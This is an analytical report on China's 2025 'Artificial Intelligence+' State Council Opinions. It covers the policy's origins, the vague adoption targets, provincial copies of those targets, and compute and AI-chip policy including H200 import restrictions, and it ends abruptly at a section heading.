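# China's August 2025 "AI+" Opinions: what the State Council ordered and how to judge whether it is being done

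## What the State Council issued and what kind of document it is

On 26 August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, published *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (2025), a directive on spreading artificial intelligence through the country's economy, public administration and daily life. It is Document No. 11 of that year and is dated 21 August. It is called the Opinions for short because it belongs to a type of document that Chinese officials call "opinions" (意见), in which the State Council sets aims for ministries and provinces and leaves the detail to them. "AI+", also translated "AI Plus", means joining AI to a named sector, as in "AI+ manufacturing". The best-known aims are a penetration rate above 70% by 2027 and above 90% by 2030 for devices with built-in AI and for agents (AI software that carries out multi-step tasks for a user), followed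 by an "intelligent economy" by 2035.

Premier Li Qiang chaired the State Council meeting that approved the text on 31 July 2025 (Zhou and Zhong, 2025, *Steps to spur consumption, enhance vitality*). The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), China's economic planning agency, wrote the text, according to Carnegie Endowment researcher Matt Sheehan's essay *China's Big AI Diffusion Plan is Here. Will it Work?*, published shortly after the release. According to a summary by the Taiwanese news site 鉅亨網, the NDRC said the document should help solve several problems: people disagreed about what AI was for, suppliers and users of AI had trouble finding each other, and projects stalled on the "last mile" before practical use.

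### From "Internet+" to "AI+"

The Opinions follow a formula, a technology plus a sector, that the government used in 2015 for "Internet+", a campaign to bring offline business online. AI was the eleventh item in that campaign, according to Geopolitechs' *China Releases "AI Plus" Policy*, a newsletter analysis from the evening the Opinions were published. Internet+ gave restaurants and taxi drivers a platform that matched them with customers, but did not change the meal or the ride itself. Chinese experts whom Geopolitechs cites call this "connection". They describe the purpose of AI+ as "empowerment", meaning that AI should change how an organisation produces and decides. This demands a good deal more of a business than joining a platform did.

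The other precedent is the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan of July 2017, in which the State Council aimed for China to lead the world in AI by 2030. *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025) describes how the Ministry of Science and Technology coordinated that plan while provinces and cities wrote their own strategies, built research parks and used subsidies to compete with one another.

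Premier Li Qiang announced the AI+ initiative on 5 March 2024 in his Government Work Report, the premier's yearly address to the legislature. The English text in Xinhua's *Report on the Work of the Government (II)* (2024) contains a promise to "launch an AI Plus initiative". A commentary in the trade newspaper China Electronics News later that month, *全产业链推动实施“人工智能+”行动* (2024), noted that the phrase was new to the Work Report, although AI had featured there several times since 2017. Singer and Sheehan instead date the announcement to the Central Economic Work Conference of 11 and 12 December 2024, the annual meeting at which the Party leadership sets economic priorities for the coming year. The conference's official readout, Xinhua's *中央经济工作会议在北京举行 习近平发表重要讲话* (2024), does list an AI+ initiative among the tasks for 2025, but this repeated Li's announcement from nine months earlier.

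The directive came nearly eighteen months after the slogan. The premier repeated the slogan in his 2025 report, promising to "continue advancing" the initiative, according to SESEC's *China Approves "AI +" Action Plan to Drive Industrial Integration* (2025). Singer and Sheehan wrote in July 2025 that the initiative still had no action plan and no division of duties among ministries. They called AI+ a "policy meme", a rallying cry that made it easier for officials to find resources. For example, Liaoning, a province in the industrial north-east, had already responded with a target of a 100-billion-yuan AI industry by 2027.

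Singer and Sheehan trace the rise of the NDRC, which drafted the Opinions, to 2023. That year it signed China's rules on generative AI in second place, behind the internet regulator and ahead of five other bodies. The order of signatures is one measure of a body's influence in the Chinese bureaucracy. The NDRC's job is to promote economic growth, and it presented AI+ as a way to do that. In an explainer that Trivium China's *The AI Plus initiative* quotes, it wrote that AI+ can "reshape the path to improving total factor productivity", meaning the part of growth that does not come from adding more workers or capital.

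### What the text contains

The Opinions open with general aims and then list six areas of application. The provisions range from practical to rather idealistic, and the table gives a sample from each area.

| Area | Examples of what the State Council wants |
|---|---|
| Science and technology | Large models built for scientific work, with shared high-quality datasets; research on how AI affects human judgement and ethics |
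| Industry | AI at every stage of manufacturing, from design to operation; farm robots, drones and AI-driven breeding |
| Consumption | Connected cars, AI phones and computers, home devices and wearables; applications for companionship |
| People's livelihoods | AI study partners and virtual teachers; AI-assisted diagnosis to strengthen basic medical care |
| Governance | AI in public tendering, disaster prevention and policing; early warning of threats to public security |
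| Global cooperation | Help for poorer countries in building AI capacity; the United Nations as the main channel for global AI governance |

The governance area also includes using AI for "precise identification of information" online. Trivium China takes this to mean better censorship, which is plausible given how Chinese authorities use the term "cyberspace governance."

Clauses 7 to 14 cover what the applications need. The State Council wants more efficient methods of training and running models. It would open up copyrighted material from publicly funded projects and let suppliers of data share in the revenue. The clause on compute covers AI chips and a national network of data centres. The State Council also wants rules that tolerate failed trials and pilot bases, state-backed centres where developers test AI for one industry before wide use. It says universities should count open-source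 work towards student credits and staff assessment, and companies may use shares and options to keep talent. The clause on policy and law covers more public money, procurement and work on AI legislation, and the last clause covers security. Sheehan thinks these measures largely restate existing policy, though he found the idea of credits for open-source work fairly new.

Two passages concern harm from AI itself. In the first, under people's livelihoods, the State Council asks officials to assess employment risk, direct innovation resources to where they can create many jobs, and reduce the shock to employment. The translation by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University has officials using AI to assess employment risk, whereas Sheehan and Geopolitechs have them assessing the risk that AI applications pose to employment. The second reading better fits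 the wording in the State Council's *国务院关于深入实施“人工智能+”行动的意见* (2025) (加强人工智能应用就业风险评估) and the rest of the sentence. Sheehan had not seen a higher-level Chinese document address unemployment from AI directly. He connects the sentence with Wuhan taxi drivers' protests against robotaxis and with what he calls rumours that the NDRC had commissioned a major study of the problem.

In the second passage, in clause 14, the State Council instructs officials to prevent risks from black-box models (systems whose reasoning nobody can trace), hallucinations (false output that a model presents as fact) and algorithmic bias. In the same clause, it calls for technical monitoring, risk warning and emergency response, under an "inclusive and prudent" approach that sorts applications by type and level of risk. The State Council does not name a responsible agency, a deadline or a threshold at which a deployment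 must stop for either passage.

### How to read such a text

The same is true of nearly everything else in the Opinions. They promise more fiscal support but set no budget and no penalties. The closing part on organisation assigns a task to only one named body, the NDRC, which is to "strengthen overall coordination". All other departments and regions should adapt the policy to their own conditions and ensure "tangible results", and successful local practice should spread through example and publicity. The State Council addresses the text to provincial governments and central ministries, so it works as an instruction inside the state. It offers companies a great deal of encouragement but imposes no duties on them.

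Sheehan warns against treating the Opinions as an inferior kind of statute. An American law prescribes what must happen, who must do it, under what authority and with how much money. He considers an executive order a closer comparison, but one that is vaguer and can influence mayors, investors, university presidents and even parents thinking about their children's careers. He describes the mechanism as "call-and-response".

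The document is the leadership's call to officials. It sets enormous goals and lists hundreds of things to promote or encourage, which lets every official know that the technology is now a priority. Officials respond first, because they expect better performance marks and faster promotion if they do something for the technology, and the list is so long that almost anything qualifies. They usually spend public money. After the 2017 plan, for example, the Party chief of a development zone in Nanjing put 8 billion yuan (about $1.3 billion) into a venture fund for AI and offered each firm that moved there 5 million yuan in research subsidies. Companies and private investors follow, hoping to profit from subsidies and preferential rules. Sheehan thinks their money and energy matter more than the subsidies do.

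Much of this is waste. Sheehan writes of technological "bridges to nowhere", and many of the projects would look indefensible if audited individually. But he argues that when a technology has uses in many industries and a large enough economic return, a large influx of money, equipment and people can speed up its development overall, even though a good part of those resources is wasted.

He admits that it is hard to establish whether this has worked before, because nobody can cleanly separate a plan's effect from existing momentum, and officials sometimes take credit for what was happening anyway. He still believes that both Internet+ and the 2017 plan had a real effect, because he watched them closely and talked with entrepreneurs, investors and students at the time. Singer and Sheehan add that Chinese start-ups' share of the world's equity funding for AI rose from 11% in 2016 to 48% in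 2017. However, the State Council issued its plan only in July 2017, so some of that increase must have had other causes. Local governments and other public bodies were also already setting up government venture funds, an average of 238 a year between 2013 and 2018, and Singer and Sheehan think the plan's contribution was to direct these existing resources toward AI. The response to a plan depends on such resources, and in 2025 Sheehan doubted that local governments still had the money or that investors still had the trust.

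The Opinions cannot be used as a checklist, because documents of this kind normally contain provisions that nobody acts on. The evidence that they are being carried out is what ministries and provinces order in response, what they pay for, and whether firms join in without payment.

### The absence of artificial general intelligence

The Opinions do not use the term artificial general intelligence (AGI, 通用人工智能), which usually means AI that matches people across most tasks. Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese institute for AI strategy, emphasized this at Davos in 2026, according to the transcript in Geopolitechs' *A Davos Discussion on China's "AI+" Policy*. Foreign analysts have argued about the term's absence because many in Washington believe that China is secretly racing the United States to AGI.

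Trivium China and Sheehan both read the omission as a sign that application comes first. Trivium China argues that AI can make up for China's shrinking workforce only if ordinary firms use it. About 22% of Chinese people are over 60, and forecasters expect that share to reach 32.5% by 2035. Sheehan argues that China has limited money, chips, talent and bureaucratic energy to devote to AI. He expected AI+ to be the Party's largest push to mobilise those resources, so its direction probably reflects what the leadership wants most. Neither rules out a parallel effort. Trivium China thinks that military research on frontier AI is highly likely, and that Beijing might well issue an AGI policy if the rest of the world keeps talking about AGI.

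Sheehan reports that Julian Gewirtz, a China analyst, has asked whether the public emphasis on applications might be a "smoke screen" for a real focus on AGI. Sheehan calls the question reasonable and leaves it to the intelligence agencies. Public documents are unlikely to settle it, since the Opinions would leave out AGI whether or not the government had a secret AGI programme.

Matthew Johnson's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy* (2025), a Jamestown Foundation brief, relies instead on what Chinese authorities have said openly. In 2020 the Beijing city government and the Ministry of Science and Technology backed a new Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence. In 2023 the city adopted measures that included "exploring new paths toward AGI", and Anhui province had a three-year action plan for general AI. Shanghai issued its own AGI programme in April 2025.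 The consultancy Sinolytics adds that the Politburo, the Party's leading body, stressed the development of AGI at a meeting in April 2023. Researchers at CSET likewise hold that China has not played down AGI, even though it is ahead of the United States in spreading AI through society.

This is good evidence that Chinese officials took an interest in AGI well before August 2025. Johnson also claims that the Opinions made "applied AGI" a national benchmark, but his case for this is weak. He infers it largely from the references to smart devices and agents, a category in which the State Council includes phones, home appliances and wearables. He also says the operating logic of the Opinions' "AI-native enterprises" is "rooted in general intelligence", but the Chinese phrase means only "based on artificial intelligence" (基于人工智能). His oldest piece of evidence, the 2017 plan, is also doubtful.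 It contains the characters 通用人工智能 in a phrase about mathematical models and theory, but Zilan Qian, in *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement*, thinks readers at the time could safely take them to mean general-purpose AI.

Qian argues that the application-first reading no longer holds as of 2026. China's 15th Five-Year Plan, the national plan for 2026 to 2030, was published in March 2026 and calls for officials to "explore pathways toward the development" of AGI, which it treats separately from general-purpose large models. The plan ranks above the Opinions, but it presents AGI only as something to explore and leaves it out of the executive summary. Qian describes Beijing as "AGI-curious, not AGI-pilled". The application-first reading still describes what the State Council asks officials to do under AI+, but it is now weaker as an account of everything China is attempting.

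The two also mix in practice, because the text is loose enough to cover frontier research as well as almost any local project. Qian reports that state-backed laboratories interpret AI+ creatively to justify work aimed at AGI. One of them, the Shanghai Innovation Institute, published research in September 2025 on a system that trains on records of its own tool use, and cited AI+'s adoption targets when presenting the work.

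## Judging the adoption targets for 2027, 2030 and 2035

The only percentages in the Opinions are the two penetration rates, over 70% by 2027 and over 90% by 2030. The State Council uses the same phrase for both, 新一代智能终端、智能体等应用普及率, which literally means "the penetration rate of applications such as new-generation smart terminals and agents". A smart terminal is a device with AI built in. The State Council doesn't define the rate, give a starting value or explain how to calculate it.

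CSET's English translation loses some of the vagueness. It translates the same Chinese term (普及率) as "penetration rate" for 2027 and "adoption rate" for 2030, so an English reader could think the measure changes. It also omits 等应用 ("and other applications").

### What the phrase leaves open

The range of devices is unclear. In the clause on consumption, the State Council's Chinese text lists examples of new-generation terminals, from AI phones to robots, followed by "and so on". It does not define an AI phone. The term could cover any smartphone that can open a chatbot, or only phones that run a generative model themselves, which are very new. China's internet regulator announced the first seven registered generative AI services that run on phones in July 2026 and three more in September, according to 人民邮电报's *7亿用户之后* (2026).

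The word 等 also makes the target ambiguous. It usually means "such as", which would let officials count chatbots, industrial software or nearly anything else with AI in it. But it can also close a complete list, in which case only terminals and agents would count. It is also unclear whether terminals and agents share one rate or must each pass 70%. Someone who owns an AI phone but has never used an agent would count toward a shared rate but not toward a separate rate for agents.

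It is also unclear whether to count people, devices or firms. CNNIC's *第57次中国互联网络发展状况统计报告* (2026), the half-yearly survey by the China Internet Network Information Center, uses 普及率 for the share of the whole population that is online, which supports counting people. But a September 2026 CNNIC report, summarised in 央视新闻's *我国生成式人工智能用户规模突破7亿人！最新报告发布* (2026), uses 应用普及率, the exact compound in the target, for the share of larger manufacturers that apply AI. The State Council also wants terminals and agents in finance, law, transport and logistics, where many of the users are businesses. Counting firms is therefore also reasonable.

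Finally, the base could be the six areas of application or the whole country. In the passage on 2027, the percentage comes straight after a goal of integrating AI with the six areas, but the passage on 2030 does not mention them. Sheehan asked several people about this, including some Chinese people with a legal or policy background. Their answers differed, and most added that the text was unclear.

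Sheehan calls the targets "wildly optimistic, borderline impossible". He thinks nobody could measure them even if the State Council had written them clearly, and concludes that they are mostly gestures. He is right that nobody can measure them as written, and an unmeasurable target can still serve as a signal to officials. But statisticians already measure several of the things the targets might mean, and how hard they are to meet depends on which one a reader chooses.

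News outlets have often decided for themselves what the target percentages are shares of, without saying so. Digital Watch's *China sets 10-year targets for mass AI adoption* describes AI use reaching 70% of the population by 2027 and 90% by 2030, with nearly one billion people using AI regularly within two years. The State Council's target mentions neither the population nor regular use. It also doesn't promise AI in 70% or 90% of the economy, which would require some measure of output. English-language reports can misstate even a clearly defined figure. TechNode's *China's generative AI user base hits 515 million, doubling in H1 2025* (2025) gives 36.5% as the share of internet users who use generative AI, but CNNIC's 36.5% is a share of the whole population. The share among internet users would have been about 46%.

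The penetration rate depends heavily on what officials count. In a hypothetical town of 1,000 people and 100 firms, 800 people own an AI phone, 400 people use a chatbot at least once a month, and 15 firms run agents. The rate is 80% if officials count phone owners, 40% if they count chatbot users, and 15% if they count firms running agents. The mayor could correctly cite the first figure to report that the town has passed the 2027 target, and a critic could just as correctly cite the last to reply that it has barely started.

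### What the real figures show

Data exist for some of these readings, and the table compares them with the 2027 target. CNNIC's half-yearly survey gives figures for the end of 2025, and its September report updates some of them to June 2026.

| What is counted | Latest figure | Compared with 70% |
|---|---|---|
| People who go online with a phone, as a share of the population | About 80%, December 2025 (calculated from CNNIC) | Already above |
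| People who have used generative AI in the past half-year, as a share of the population | Over 50%, mid-2026 (央视新闻) | Up to 20 points short |
| People who use an AI assistant built into a mobile device, as a share of the population | About 18%, December 2025 (calculated from CNNIC) | Far short |
| Industrial firms that use large models and agents | 47.5%, 2025 (IDC, cited by CNNIC) | More than 20 points short |
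| Larger manufacturers that apply AI | Over 30%, June 2026 (央视新闻) | Less than halfway |

If every smartphone counts, China had met the 2027 target before the State Council set it, since about 78% of the population was already going online by phone at the end of 2024. Counting every smartphone is therefore an unlikely reading of the target, although it would be convenient for an official who has to report success.

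The share of people who use generative AI is the measure closest to how most outlets present the target. According to CNNIC, it rose from 17.7% in December 2024 to 36.5% in June 2025 and 42.8%, or 602 million people, in December 2025. By mid-2026 there were more than 700 million users, a number that 王 (2026), in *我国生成式人工智能用户规模突破7亿人*, describes as an estimate. Since the jump in early 2025, the share has risen by roughly six or seven percentage points every half-year. If it keeps rising at seven points per half-year, it will reach about 71% at the end of 2027. On this reading the target is demanding but no longer "borderline impossible".

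This measure is generous, though, because CNNIC counts anyone who has used a generative AI product or service in the past half-year, even if they only asked a chatbot one question. It is also of little use for measuring the adoption of agents, which the State Council names in the target. CNNIC reports that 76.0% of users have AI answer questions and 47.8% have it make or edit pictures and video, but its list of purposes has no entry for agents. Use of AI assistant and office apps more than doubled in a year, which 人民邮电报 takes as a sign that users are moving from asking questions to getting things done. That may well be true, but a count of app sessions cannot show how many people hand tasks to an agent.

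The 2030 target would be much harder to reach on the same basis, because 90% of the population is more than the share that is online. That share was 80.1% at the end of 2025, up from 73.0% four years earlier. At the same pace it would be about 89% at the end of 2030, just short of the target even if everyone online used AI. Of the 279 million people who are offline, about 63 million are children under six, and over half of the others are 60 or older. Among people aged six and over, the most common reason given for staying offline is not understanding computers or the internet. The rate is already higher when measured as a share of internet users, since 700 million people are about 62% of those who were online in December.

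The data on devices in the stricter sense are poor. CNNIC writes that AI is spreading faster among phones, but gives no share for AI phones or AI computers. Among internet users, 26.9% go online with a wearable, 20.8% with a smart home device and 4.4% with a robot. CNNIC also found that 38.7% of internet users had bought smart hardware online within half a year, but that category includes smartphones and tablets in general, and purchases are a poor guide to ownership.

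People can also own an AI device without using its AI much. About 41% of generative AI users use the assistant that comes with their phone or other mobile device, which is the basis for the 18% in the table. Users of phone makers' assistants spend an average of 5.7 minutes a month on them, compared with 143.2 minutes for the apps of internet and AI companies. As people replace old phones, the share who own an AI phone could pass 70% with very little change in what they do.

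The figures for AI use by firms are hard to reconcile. According to the market research company IDC, the share of Chinese industrial firms using large models and agents rose from 9.6% in 2024 to 47.5% in 2025. CNNIC took these numbers from an NDRC web page dated 29 August 2025, three days after the State Council published the Opinions, so the 47.5% cannot describe the whole of 2025. Yet CNNIC's September 2026 report puts the share of larger manufacturers that apply any AI technology at only somewhat over 30%. That share should be the higher of the two, because it covers a broader technology at a later date. The two counts must differ in which firms they cover or what they count as use, and the higher figure deserves less weight until IDC's sample and definition are known.

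Local surveys help only a little. 魏敏's *智赋制造 提质升级* (2026) describes a survey of 200 manufacturers of all sizes by the Hefei office of the National Bureau of Statistics. Of these firms, 33.7% had AI innovations of their own, averaging about five each, and 44.0% had reduced costs with AI, by an average of 7.1%. The article does not give the overall share of firms that use AI, but it must be at least the 44% that reduced costs with it. Hefei is also a favourable case, because it is home to the speech-recognition company iFlytek and a large AI industrial park, and it spent 2.167 billion yuan of dedicated public money on AI between 2021 and 2025.

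The bureau's Qingdao office ran a similar survey on health care, which falls under another of the six areas. Half of the medical institutions it asked had introduced AI products, and 47.6% of 160 residents said they had used one. Both cities' samples are small, both cities promote AI, and adoption was still below 70% in each. There is no usable figure for all firms in the country. CNNIC counts 64.69 million small and medium-sized enterprises, nearly three-quarters of them micro-enterprises, so a rate for larger manufacturers is a poor guide to the typical Chinese business.

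### How provinces copied the number

Provincial governments could have supplied the missing definitions, but Chongqing, a south-western city with the rank of a province, set higher targets instead. Its action plan, *重庆市推动“人工智能+”行动方案*, dated 13 December 2025, aims for over 70% by 2026, a year ahead of the national target, and over 80% by 2027. The plan repeats the national phrase almost word for word, with no definition or baseline.

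The city's longer-term plan for AI, 重庆市人民政府's *重庆市“十五五”人工智能发展规划（2026—2030年）* (2026), dates from 31 July 2026 and adds the 90% target for 2030. Its table of 13 indicators has a column for 2025. Several entries are exact, such as 392 AI companies, 85 high-quality datasets and 30 combined "AI+" applications. The entry for the penetration rate is a dash, and the plan gives no method for calculating it. Without a starting value, nobody can tell how much progress Chongqing has made toward its goal of passing 70% by 2026.

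The city government also labels the 90% target "anticipatory" (预期性), a Chinese planning term for an outcome the government expects but does not guarantee. Only two of the 13 indicators are binding, and both concern content: illegal information may make up at most 5% of training data, and at least 90% of what models generate must pass inspection. The city promises to set up statistics on the intelligent economy and a system for monitoring key AI indicators, in line with national arrangements (按照国家部署), and to carry out a mid-term evaluation. Chongqing thus appears to have been waiting for a national method of measurement in July 2026, eleven months after the State Council set the target.

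Jilin, in the north-east, still used the same formula in November 2026. Its AI+ plan targets an adoption rate of over 90% by 2030, according to 第一财经's *吉林：到2030年新一代智能终端、智能体等应用普及率超90％* (2026). Jilin and Chongqing have very different economies, and the identical number suggests that officials took it from the Opinions rather than from an estimate of local conditions. A province's announcement that it has reached 70% or 90% will mean little unless it comes with a definition, a base and a survey.

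### The goals without numbers

The remaining goals in the same passage have dates but no figures. By 2027 the "core industries" of the intelligent economy should be growing rapidly. By 2030 the intelligent economy should be an important "growth pole", meaning a source of economic growth. By 2035 China should have fully entered a new stage of the intelligent economy and intelligent society, to support the Party's existing aim of "basically" achieving socialist modernisation by then.

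The goal has since risen in official rank. *Toward a smart economy* (Ma, 2026) points out that the premier's Government Work Report of March 2026 was the first to include creating new forms of "smart economy", as Chinese state media usually translate the term. But the report did not set a threshold for meeting the goal.

Estimates of size differ by a factor of four. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state research institute, puts the AI industry at over 1.2 trillion yuan in 2025, up 40% from the year before. Applications made up 55% of that, Xinhua reported in October 2026. A second state institute, the China Center for Information Industry Development (CCID), puts the core industries of the smart economy at 4.77 trillion yuan for the same year, up from 2.0 trillion in 2023. It forecasts 12.6 trillion for 2030 (Ma, 2026, *China's AI core industry to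 hit 12.6t yuan by 2030*).

Much of the gap probably comes from what each institute includes. *智能经济的“五维”架构体系与核心产业规模* (2026), by 高婴劢, 马晓凯 and colleagues at CCID, defines the core industries as the manufacture of smart products plus smart technology services. This can include a great deal of ordinary electronics. The State Council does not say which industries it means, so either total could serve as the official one. Chongqing also has a target here, 250 billion yuan by 2030, and again gives a dash instead of a 2025 value.

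The 2027 goal is the easiest to meet, because the industry is already growing by 40% a year or more on either estimate and the State Council has not defined "rapidly". The goals for 2030 and 2035 concern the whole economy, so the size of the AI industry is the wrong measure for them. *Smart economy gateway to immense potential* (Ma, 2026) quotes economist Huang Qunhui, who describes the smart economy as both AI in traditional industries and new kinds of business built on AI. The AI industry's total counts the companies that sell AI but misses most of what their customers gain. If a steelworks uses AI to waste less ore, the benefit appears in the steel industry's results. The AI industry can also grow because customers spend heavily on AI that does nothing for their output.

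For the plan period from 2021 to 2025, the government set a target that was easier to check, which was for the core industries of the digital economy to reach 10% of GDP. The share is measured by value added, which leaves out what firms buy from one another. The statistics bureau reported 10.5% for 2024, so anyone could see that the country had met the target a year early. An equivalent target for the "growth pole" would set a minimum for AI's share of each year's growth in GDP or productivity. The State Council has set no such minimum for 2030, and for 2035 it describes a stage of development that its own officials will have to declare reached.

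## Judging the provisions on compute, coordination and AI chips

Clause 9 of the Opinions covers "intelligent compute" (智能算力), the computing power that companies build to train and run AI models. It sets out eight tasks in three sentences and contains no numbers. The table describes each task in physical terms and lists the evidence that would show it is being carried out.

| Task in clause 9 | What it means physically | Evidence that would count |
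|---|---|---|
| AI chips and enabling software | Processors for AI, and the programs developers need to use them | Independent speed tests; large models trained entirely on Chinese chips |
| Very large computing clusters | Tens of thousands of chips on one site, with links fast enough to work on one model | Clusters in operation, their size and how often faults stop them |
| Better siting of data centres | Building where there is power, land and demand | Projects that planners refuse or cancel |
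| National integrated compute network | Fast lines between data centres, and software that sends work to free capacity | Hours of computing that move between sites |
| East-West Compute Transfer | Western data centres, with cheaper land and power, working for eastern customers | Share of western capacity that eastern customers use |
| Joint planning of data, compute, power and networks | Grid connections, storage and fibre that are ready when the chips arrive | Time between installing chips and running them at full load |
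| Matching supply and demand | A market where owners list spare capacity and buyers rent it | Volume rented, and at what price |
| Standardised cloud services | Renting computing in fixed units instead of buying servers | Share of firms' computing that runs in the cloud |

The Opinions set no target for total computing power, no budget and no required share for Chinese-made chips, and they do not ban foreign chips. The Chinese text never uses 国产, the normal word for "domestically made". The word 自主, which officials use for technological self-reliance, appears only in a phrase about self-directed learning in schools. "Secure and controllable" (安全可控), which also often hints at avoiding foreign technology, appears only in the general aims.

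Clause 9 uses the word 攻坚 for innovation in chips. It literally means storming a fortified position, and officials use it for technologies that China finds hard to master. The State Council evidently means Chinese chips, since it has little reason to promote innovation at Nvidia. Even so, an official who filled a new data centre with Nvidia chips would not violate the clause.

### Measures that favour Chinese chips

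The pressure to buy Chinese chips comes from separate measures, which outsiders know mainly through press reports. In November 2025 Reuters reported that regulators had told data centres with any state funding to use only Chinese AI chips, and to remove foreign ones from projects less than 30% complete. The same month the Financial Times reported that Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia were cutting electricity bills by up to half for large data centres that used Chinese chips. Subsidising electricity makes sense because Chinese chips generally use more power than Nvidia's for the same work. Both reports relied on unnamed sources, so the exact terms are uncertain.

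Control over imports has had the most visible effect in 2026. The chip at issue is Nvidia's H200, which is not the company's newest but has capabilities that Chinese chips cannot yet match. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since 2022. President Trump said in 2025 that he would allow H200 sales to approved Chinese customers, and in January 2026 his government began reviewing applications individually, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Washington approved ten buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) describes licences for Nvidia and AMD chips from December 2025 to May 2026, all labelled "Approved, not shipped".

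Beijing then held back the chips. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, dates the first deliveries, to ByteDance and Tencent, to August 2026. In November about 600,000 H200s were still in Hong Kong without approval to enter the mainland, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). By then several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each. Officials had reportedly told companies in July that they could buy limited numbers for training models, perhaps fewer than 200,000 in all, but should prefer Chinese chips for inference (running a finished model).

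This policy keeps a large amount of computing power out of use in mainland China. An H200 has a rated speed of just under one PFLOPS, or a million billion calculations a second, in the 16-bit format that Chinese officials use for their totals. The Hong Kong stock would therefore add about 590 EFLOPS (one EFLOPS is 1,000 PFLOPS). That is almost a quarter of the 2,592 EFLOPS that China had at the end of September 2026, according to Xinhua's *工信部：9月底我国智能算力规模同比增长146%* (2026). Buyers want the chips. AsiaOne reports that an eight-chip H200 server cost more than 6 million yuan on the mainland by the end of October, about three times its price a year earlier. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had also ordered more than 3 million of a weaker Nvidia card that US rules allow.

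On 17 November Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company had stopped shipping licensed H200-generation chips to China. It had sold $2.4 billion worth in the quarter ended 25 October. Kress gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent, AsiaOne reports. US controls still cover Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips. Chinese import policy had become a tighter limit on the H200 than US controls even before Nvidia stopped shipping.

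Chinese chipmakers cannot yet fill the gap. Liang (2026), in *Huawei's Ascend 910C sold out in China*, reports that the 910C had sold out by August 2026 and that Chinese chips still could not fully replace the H200. At its annual conference in September, Huawei brought the training version of its Ascend 960 forward by nine months but admitted that supply could not keep up with demand, according to Peddie (2026) in *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*.

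Market shares look much better for Huawei. Deng (2026), in *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China's AI chip market*, expects the two Chinese companies to dominate the market for AI servers. In ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026), Huawei's Eric Xu says that Ascend chips already outsell Nvidia's in China, although the company concedes that data on Nvidia's share are hard to collect. Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market* cites analysts who forecast that share. But shares are a poor measure of success while Beijing keeps most competing chips in a Hong Kong warehouse, because Chinese firms could supply 90% of the market and still leave buyers short of chips.

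### Why software matters as much as hardware

A fast chip is of little use without software that lets programmers use its speed. Developers usually write a model in a general framework such as PyTorch, which breaks the work into many small mathematical operations. Each operation needs a short program written for the particular chip. Nvidia has been building these programs since 2007 as part of CUDA, its set of programming tools, and much AI code depends on them.

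A team that moves to Huawei's chips must check that every operation has a Huawei version, write the missing ones and find out why any results differ. If one important operation runs slowly, much of the chip sits idle. Training is harder to move than inference because thousands of chips also have to exchange results for weeks without errors. This may be why Beijing makes its exceptions for training.

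Trivium China argued in August 2025 that Nvidia's CUDA software protects the company more than its hardware does, and that Huawei's alternative lagged significantly. It therefore expected Huawei or its rivals to receive considerable state support under clause 9's reference to "enabling software". A year later, Huawei was still aiming to make its Ascend chips run every AI model, according to The Irish Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s answer to Nvidia AI chips* (2026).

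There has been some progress. CAICT tested Chinese chips running DeepSeek's R1 model and published the results in its *人工智能产业发展研究报告（2025年）* (2026). After engineers had tuned the hardware and software together, some of the chips were roughly as accurate as the Nvidia H800 system in DeepSeek's technical report. CAICT concludes that they are good enough for practical use in industry. However, this result covers only whether the chips give the right answers, not how quickly or at what cost, and it concerns running R1 rather than training it.

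### Getting more from each chip

The State Council also responds to scarce chips in clause 7, which asks for research on more efficient training and inference. Trivium China reads this as an attempt to get round US controls by building systems that need less compute. One example is sparse attention, which DeepSeek and Moonshot have both developed and CAICT lists among the common ways of cutting costs. A standard model compares each word with all the others in a text, so a text twice as long needs about four times as many comparisons. Sparse attention limits the comparisons to the parts most likely to matter. Developers also store numbers with fewer digits, which lets a chip process more of them per second.

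CAICT measured how well 11 Chinese platforms served R1 to customers in February and September 2025. Average output rose from 17.86 to 26.76 tokens (words or parts of words) per second, and the wait for the first token fell from 3.07 seconds to 1.02. CAICT credits better scheduling and inference software, but some of the gain could also have come from extra chips.

Efficiency does not remove the shortage, though. Companies with plenty of Nvidia chips can use the same methods, so China's relative position may not improve. Demand is also growing faster than the savings. CAICT expected customers' use of models on public clouds to reach 2,000 trillion tokens in 2025, compared with the 114 trillion that IDC counted for 2024.

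### What coordination can and cannot do

Coordination can get more work from chips already installed. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that 10,000 accelerators (AI chips) are busy 30% of the time. If a national platform finds enough jobs to keep them busy 60% of the time, they do twice as much work. At the old rate, the owners would have needed another 10,000 chips to do that much.

To achieve this, the platform must track which chips are free, their type and their price, then send the job and its data to the right place and return the result. Distance makes this harder. Light travels through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a signal takes at least 20 milliseconds to cover 2,000 kilometres and come back. Someone waiting for a chatbot will not notice that delay, but it may be too long for controlling a factory machine. Large datasets are also slow to move. A petabyte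 (a million gigabytes) takes more than nine days over a 10-gigabit-per-second line.

Training a large model is the hardest computing job to spread across sites. The chips exchange intermediate results many times, and they must finish each exchange before starting the next step. Distant sites can exchange results less often, but this complicates the training, so a big job normally stays on one site or on a few that are close together. Ten thousand idle chips scattered over 50 cities are therefore no substitute for a single 10,000-chip cluster when training a large model.

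Idle chips also can't take on all the waiting work, because programs are written for particular makes of chip. A program written for Nvidia chips will not run on an idle Ascend chip without changes, and using both in one training job is harder still. If half of the extra work in the example needs a different make from the idle chips, use rises to only 45%, and the gain is 1,500 chips' worth of work instead of 3,000. Software that made it easier to run programs on different makes would make the national network more useful, even if no chip became faster.

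### What has followed

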